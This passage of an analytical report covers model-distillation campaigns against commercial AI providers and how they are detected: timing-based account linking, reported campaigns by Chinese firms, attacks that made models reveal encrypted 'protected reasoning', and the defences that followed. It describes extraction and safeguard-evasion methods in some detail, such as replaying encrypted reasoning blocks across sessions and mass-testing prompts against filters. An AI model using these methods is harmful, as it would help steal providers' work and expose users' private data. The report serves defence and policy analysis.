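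The 42% figure comes from one small model, two training runs and one set of 400 problems, on which the gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The figure also depends on the model initially lacking the skill. Another small model, which already had some mathematical ability, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions, and padding the campaign did not measurably reduce its improvement.

The figure is even less informative about training records, because a caller who recovers 42% of a psychiatric letter may already have the diagnosis, while a campaign that collects 42% of the useful answers may produce only a poor copy of a model. The hospital could count the questions about each patient across all accounts. If 20 accounts were each used to ask one question about the same patient, the total would show a pattern that isn't visible in any single account, though a ward team caring for that patient would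 produce the same total.

### What request times reveal

A campaign with thousands of accounts needs software to decide which account sends each request. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a November follow-up, shows that this software can leave a pattern in the times when requests arrive and answers finish. The method does not use the text of the queries. Both studies are preprints by Khilar alone, and their code is public.

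Suppose a program runs eight workers that share 40 API keys. Each worker repeatedly picks a key at random, sends a request and waits for the answer. The total number of requests in progress never exceeds eight and stays fairly steady, because a worker that finishes with one key soon starts on another. Forty independent users would not coordinate their requests this way, so their total would vary much more.

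Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key i and N is the total for all the keys. Independent keys give R = 1. If workers are busy for a share p of the time and choose among M keys at random,

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With p at 0.8 and M at 40, R is about 0.2, so the total varies a fifth as much as it would with independent users. Other software leaves different patterns. For example, if a program goes through its keys in a fixed order, keys next to each other in the list tend to be busy at overlapping times.

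The method works best when the provider knows some of the accounts, called a seed. It scores every other account in three ways: whether it tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle, whether its requests start just after theirs end, and whether it is busy at the same time as they are. It chooses among these scores by hiding each seed account in turn and checking which score best finds it again.

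Khilar rates the resulting rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen account from the group ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Given 20% of a group, the method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for four of the ways of sharing keys that Khilar tested. This held both among 742 keys on a live test system and for simulated groups added to real logs, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models.

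Even with a high AUC, many unrelated accounts can rank near the top of the list. With 700 unrelated accounts and an AUC of 0.95, an average of 35 rank above each campaign account. In an earlier test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the group contained, and 72% of them belonged to the group. Rankings were less accurate, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.81, when the software kept using one key until the provider refused it or a time limit ran out. The rankings were no better than chance when each key handled one long task for an AI agent.

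Timing can show that accounts share software, but not why they share it. One of the four groups with high scores was a simulated company that spread its own work over ten keys. Its keys ranked at 1.00 on the test system, and the classifier gave the company the same label as a campaign that chose its keys at random.

Without a seed, the method worked badly on real traffic. In all three hours of Chutes logs, it missed a simulated group that used its keys in a fixed order. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would have spread the counts much more widely, with a standard deviation of about 14. One program was almost certainly sending requests through these accounts in turn, but Khilar could not tell who ran it and notes that sharing accounts this way may be legitimate.

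Legitimate groups like this limit how much a provider can rely on timing alone. If there are ten such groups for every extraction campaign, and the method flags all the groups and campaigns, only about 9% of alarms are correct.

Some campaigns also produce the same timing as independent users, and Khilar proves that no timing test can separate the two. In tests on the Chutes background, avoiding detection cut a campaign's speed to 55–61% of normal when each account had a tight quota and the campaign could run few requests at once. When quotas were loose, it barely slowed the campaign.

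### Testing a suspected link

A provider can also make a small, random change to one group of accounts and see whether activity on other accounts changes. In the timing study, Khilar delayed the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If requests on another account started later after delayed answers than after ordinary ones, the same software was probably controlling both accounts. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce such a difference.

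The test linked separate halves of several simulated groups. The delay added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer when applied to everyone, and Khilar recommends using it only on accounts already under suspicion. Irregular pauses in the client's software can hide the effect.

In the October study, Khilar simulated a stronger intervention that slowed a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checked whether its work moved to other accounts. When some accounts remained unflagged, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it took 12 weeks, and a legitimate team that moved work between accounts also triggered it in 82% to 98% of runs. The hospital could not slow doctors' access at random, but it might try the test on an outside partner whose work was not urgent.

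### What each kind of data contributes

Providers also have payment, network and device data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tracing campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing.

| Evidence | What a match suggests | Innocent explanation |
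|---|---|---|
| Content | The accounts are collecting the same kind of answer | Students share an assignment, or a customer is testing the model |
| Timing | The same software controls the accounts | A company spreads its work over several keys |
| Payment | The same person or firm pays for the accounts | A parent company pays for its subsidiaries |
| Network or device | The requests come through the same connection or machine | Everyone in a hospital shares one address |

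Of these signals, only content relates directly to what the accounts are taking. Payment and network data can link accounts before they have sent enough queries to analyse, but a determined operator can use different payment details and networks for each account. Timing can then link accounts that were bought separately and share only the software that runs them.

The content and timing methods are most useful together, because the accounts that the first finds can seed the second. When the size-weighted content detector raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. That is roughly the 20% that the timing method needs. However, Khilar tested the two steps on different data, because WildChat does not record exactly when requests began and the Chutes records contain only accounts,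 models and times. Nobody has yet shown the two steps working together on one real campaign.

A provider that has linked some accounts through payment data can also use the content of their queries to find more. When Khilar gave the October monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found nearly all the others, bringing the total to 96% to 100%, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Results in practice would probably be worse, because the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and used thresholds that a real provider could not have set in advance. Even so, at that scale, starting with some accounts already linked by other data helped far more than searching the queries alone.

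### Sharing evidence between providers

Attackers can divide their accounts among several providers so that each has too few to notice. They can also reach a model through a cloud platform, which may hold the payment records while the model's developer has the queries. If companies shared evidence, one could start its own search from accounts another had found.

Anthropic says other companies helped it confirm who was behind some campaigns, and that it shares technical indicators with AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It also publishes findings in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) so that other developers can recognise similar patterns. Neither company statements nor Khilar's experiments measure how many more campaigns providers would catch by pooling their data.

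To start a search, providers may need to share only a coded identifier for a payment card or a description of a repeated template. This exposes less about customers than sharing whole query logs or embeddings of them. The provider that recorded the timing patterns is best placed to analyse them, using seed accounts supplied by other providers.

Shared evidence can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a research group for testing a model from ten accounts, the group could lose access everywhere. Wrong approvals can spread too, which follows from Douceur's result on vouching. If providers accept each other's verified customers without further checks, someone who gets false identities verified by the least careful provider can use them with all the others. Each provider should therefore respond to a shared warning or approval by checking its own records, and should record where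 the information came from so that it can correct its decision if the original finding was wrong.

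## Recorded extraction campaigns and the providers' responses

Since early 2026, AI companies have published figures on extraction campaigns against their own models, so the experiments can be compared with real cases. The operators mostly wanted to extract the models' abilities and the reasoning behind their answers. In February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. That is a small number for a commercial API, since one account could send 100,000 prompts in 20 minutes at 5,000 requests a minute, the lowest of OpenAI's listed limits for GPT-6 Astra.

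### The accounts behind 16 million exchanges

The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

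The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate user asking 40 questions a day would reach in 17 working days. This may be why counting each account's queries was not enough, although usage probably varied widely between accounts. Anthropic describes a pattern visible only across accounts, in which hundreds of accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times in total, all targeting the same narrow ability.

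Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence. It used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers at the company, and it matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot repeat the attribution.

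The campaigns grew over the summer. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the totals can't be used to rank the companies by how intensively they used Claude.

| Company | Period | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
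| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every 100 seconds. Anthropic's lowest listed limit for Claude Fable 5 is 4,000 requests a minute, so such a limit would hardly have slowed the campaign. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

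Moonshot's traffic was even harder to tell from ordinary use because some of it came from real customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Monitoring the content of queries is least effective against this kind of forwarding.

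SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought some of its training data, including conversations that ordinary users had held with Claude through intermediaries that logged and sold the text. Those users were not trying to extract anything, so a detector that looks for extraction queries would have found none.

### What the US agencies recommended

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

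The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs including continuous use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Legitimate software can show the first two. For example, an insurer's claims system may run all night and may start at full volume on its first day.

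The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A provider might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or switch the caller to a weaker model without saying so. This is riskier than a refusal if the suspicion is wrong. A hospital that built its assistant on a commercial model could receive worse answers for weeks without being told it had been flagged, so it would have no reason to appeal. The advisory also says that some distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so they may be the most likely to notice.

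The third recommendation is to share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access to many models.

The advisory accuses DeepSeek of drawing on Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. The error may be only in the dates, but it is a reason not to treat the list of models as a precise record of what each company took and when.

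### OpenAI and the protected reasoning

The next campaign to become public targeted a model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from the model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, calls this record "protected reasoning".

The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning in readable answers, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, entering a database or reaching stored conversations. The campaign is therefore a clear case of exfiltration through outputs, although the protected information was not training data.

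According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had disrupted the whole cluster by 28 July.

Each user made about four requests on average over the two days. No practical rate limit would have blocked so few, and AdvGuard's group score, which needs 30 linked queries in a session, would not have applied. OpenAI could find the cluster because the prompts resembled each other across accounts.

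The weakness lay in how the system handled encrypted reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the provider gives the customer's software an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each later request so the provider doesn't have to store it. One method the operators used was to present a block from one conversation to a model in another. The model could read the block, and the system didn't check whether the person presenting it should have access, so in effect anyone who held the block could use it, as with an API key.

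OpenAI closed a pathway that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. It also added checks that hold back streamed output if it might expose reasoning, and strengthened the protections between users, organisations and model families. Protection between model families matters because a weaker model can undo a stronger one's protection. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a research paper cited by Tom's Hardware, describes tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July that got a provider's weaker models to write out reasoning its frontier model had produced in encrypted form. After the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked.

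OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also did not say how many of the 15,000 users it connected to Moonshot. It gave no success rate, so the 16,000 requests are a count of attempts, and the amount of reasoning taken is unknown.

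### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic reported similar attacks in September, saying that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved records of Claude's reasoning and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions. On 12 October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%.

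Claude's API returns reasoning as encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On some models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can have the model read it. If another account sends the block, the API drops it and continues. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic also stops older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

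The account check also protects privacy. Suppose a psychiatrist shares a transcript in which the assistant reasoned about a patient's history before giving a brief answer. The reasoning is still in the file, hidden in encrypted form, and without the check, someone who obtained the file might recover it.

The first check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it so far applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because distillation is most concentrated there. Exempting older accounts gives resellers a reason to look for them.

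Anthropic's two-stage classifier looks for requests that try, openly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. In such designs, the first stage usually screens all traffic with little compute and the second examines what the first has flagged, which reduces false alarms. Internal and external testers looked for ways around the filters, and Anthropic fixed those they found. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, it compares the system's robustness with that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

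If the rate of below 0.1% applies to each request, the classifier could still wrongly block up to 20 requests a day at a hospital where 500 staff each send Claude 40 requests a day. The real number might be much lower, because doctors seldom ask a model to write out its reasoning in full. Software developers testing their own products may do so more often.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of linked accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also caps the usage of persistent abusers. When its systems find signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can also require the account holder to prove their identity.

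Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. Previously, a caller could try thousands of prompts and pay only for those that worked. Anthropic had seen one company test more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then use the successful ones in a larger campaign. The charge makes such a search more expensive, though a company that pays with stolen cards may not bear the cost.

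### How Anthropic measured the fall

The 90% to 99% figure refers to reasoning tokens that distillers extracted on Anthropic's platform. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured this itself and that no independent auditor has checked it.

Anthropic can only count what was extracted by distillers it recognises. If some campaigns became better hidden at the same time, the count would miss their data and overstate the fall. The figure also excludes data taken from other companies, and Anthropic has seen distillers turn to other companies' models. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

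The amount left after a reduction also matters. A 90% fall in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three February campaigns combined. A 99% fall would leave about 1.5 million. These figures illustrate only the scale, because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different measures.

Outsiders can check some of the mechanisms. A developer can alter an earlier message and see whether the API returns the promised error, and researchers can repeat a known attack, as those who found the July weakness did. But only Anthropic can see the traffic needed to calculate the fall. KultureGeek reports that the company has not yet observed an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. The company also does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger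 Claude de ses copieurs*.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports a test in which automated attackers that adapted to the defences tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first protected, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and its newer safeguards. A controlled test avoids having to identify real distillers, but this one covers only the attacks that OpenAI's system devised. If the 0.2% rate held for each separate request, 16,000 requests would still produce about 32 successes, which would be of little use for training a model.

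### What legitimate developers have to change

Developers' software often edits conversations in progress. It may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders or change which tools the model can use. Any of these edits can now trigger an error, because distillers used similar ones to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

A developer can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning and continue, but Claude may then have to repeat work. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the output tokens the customer pays for, and recommends dropping reasoning only as a temporary measure. It also offers test versions of features that summarise conversations and change the available tools without editing earlier messages. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications do not have to change anything.

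Legitimate customers can also be charged for a request that a filter blocked by mistake. Anthropic limits these charges to filters that it says are wrong less than 0.1% of the time, which keeps the sums small for most customers. The company says it has also turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, which cost it revenue.

### Replies and objections

In July, before the US agencies and the two companies published their September reports, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had used talks in July to defend distillation as a standard technique.

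The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, and Anthropic distils its own models to make smaller ones. The dispute is therefore about permission and how much the Chinese companies depended on distillation. The advisory calls it the core of their development strategy, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Counts of exchanges cannot settle how much the companies depended on it, because they cover only part of what determines a new model's capabilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says those capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer collects and partly on the computing power available for training.

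Critics also object that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. KultureGeek contrasts Anthropic's strict protection of Claude's outputs with its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. This is a strong objection to any general claim that nobody should train a model on material without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of several copyrighted novels from a Claude model, so Anthropic has sold access to a system that can reproduce other people's writing. But the objection does not answer the allegations of stolen payment cards, false identities and secret forwarding of customers' data, because those acts would be wrong whatever Anthropic trained on.

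The law may protect providers less than their language suggests. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that trade-secret law fits ordinary outputs poorly because it requires owners to make reasonable efforts to keep information secret, and anyone with an account can get those outputs. LawAI says the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning that the provider does not publish. Anthropic reported in September that some did, so a trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning may be stronger than one over 16 million ordinary answers.

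### What the campaigns show about training records

These campaigns tested identity checks, usage limits and detection against well-funded organisations that needed an enormous amount of output. Cutting that output by 90% can seriously damage such a project, but it would do much less to protect a memorised discharge letter, which a caller might recover in four queries. The new classifiers are also designed to detect attempts to obtain a model's reasoning, so they would probably not block a request to finish a letter.

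In some of the campaigns, personal data leaked through the prompts rather than the model's outputs. When Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their customers' conversations to Claude, they passed on names, email addresses, company documents and, in some cases, working login details. Anthropic says that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers probably did not know this was happening. The companies then trained on these exchanges, so their later models may have memorised any personal details that were not removed first.

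The clearest evidence that deployed models leak training text still comes from researchers, such as the teams of Nasr and Ahmed. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* lists an attack that made a model reveal its training data among the ways researchers and others have bypassed safeguards. None of this work measures how often malicious users have extracted a particular person's record.

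Company reports are a poor guide to that frequency. Such a caller is easy to miss, and a provider has less reason to publicise what it finds than in a case of distillation, where the provider itself is wronged. Reporting a leaked medical record means admitting that it failed to protect a patient, so the provider may tell only the regulator and the people affected.
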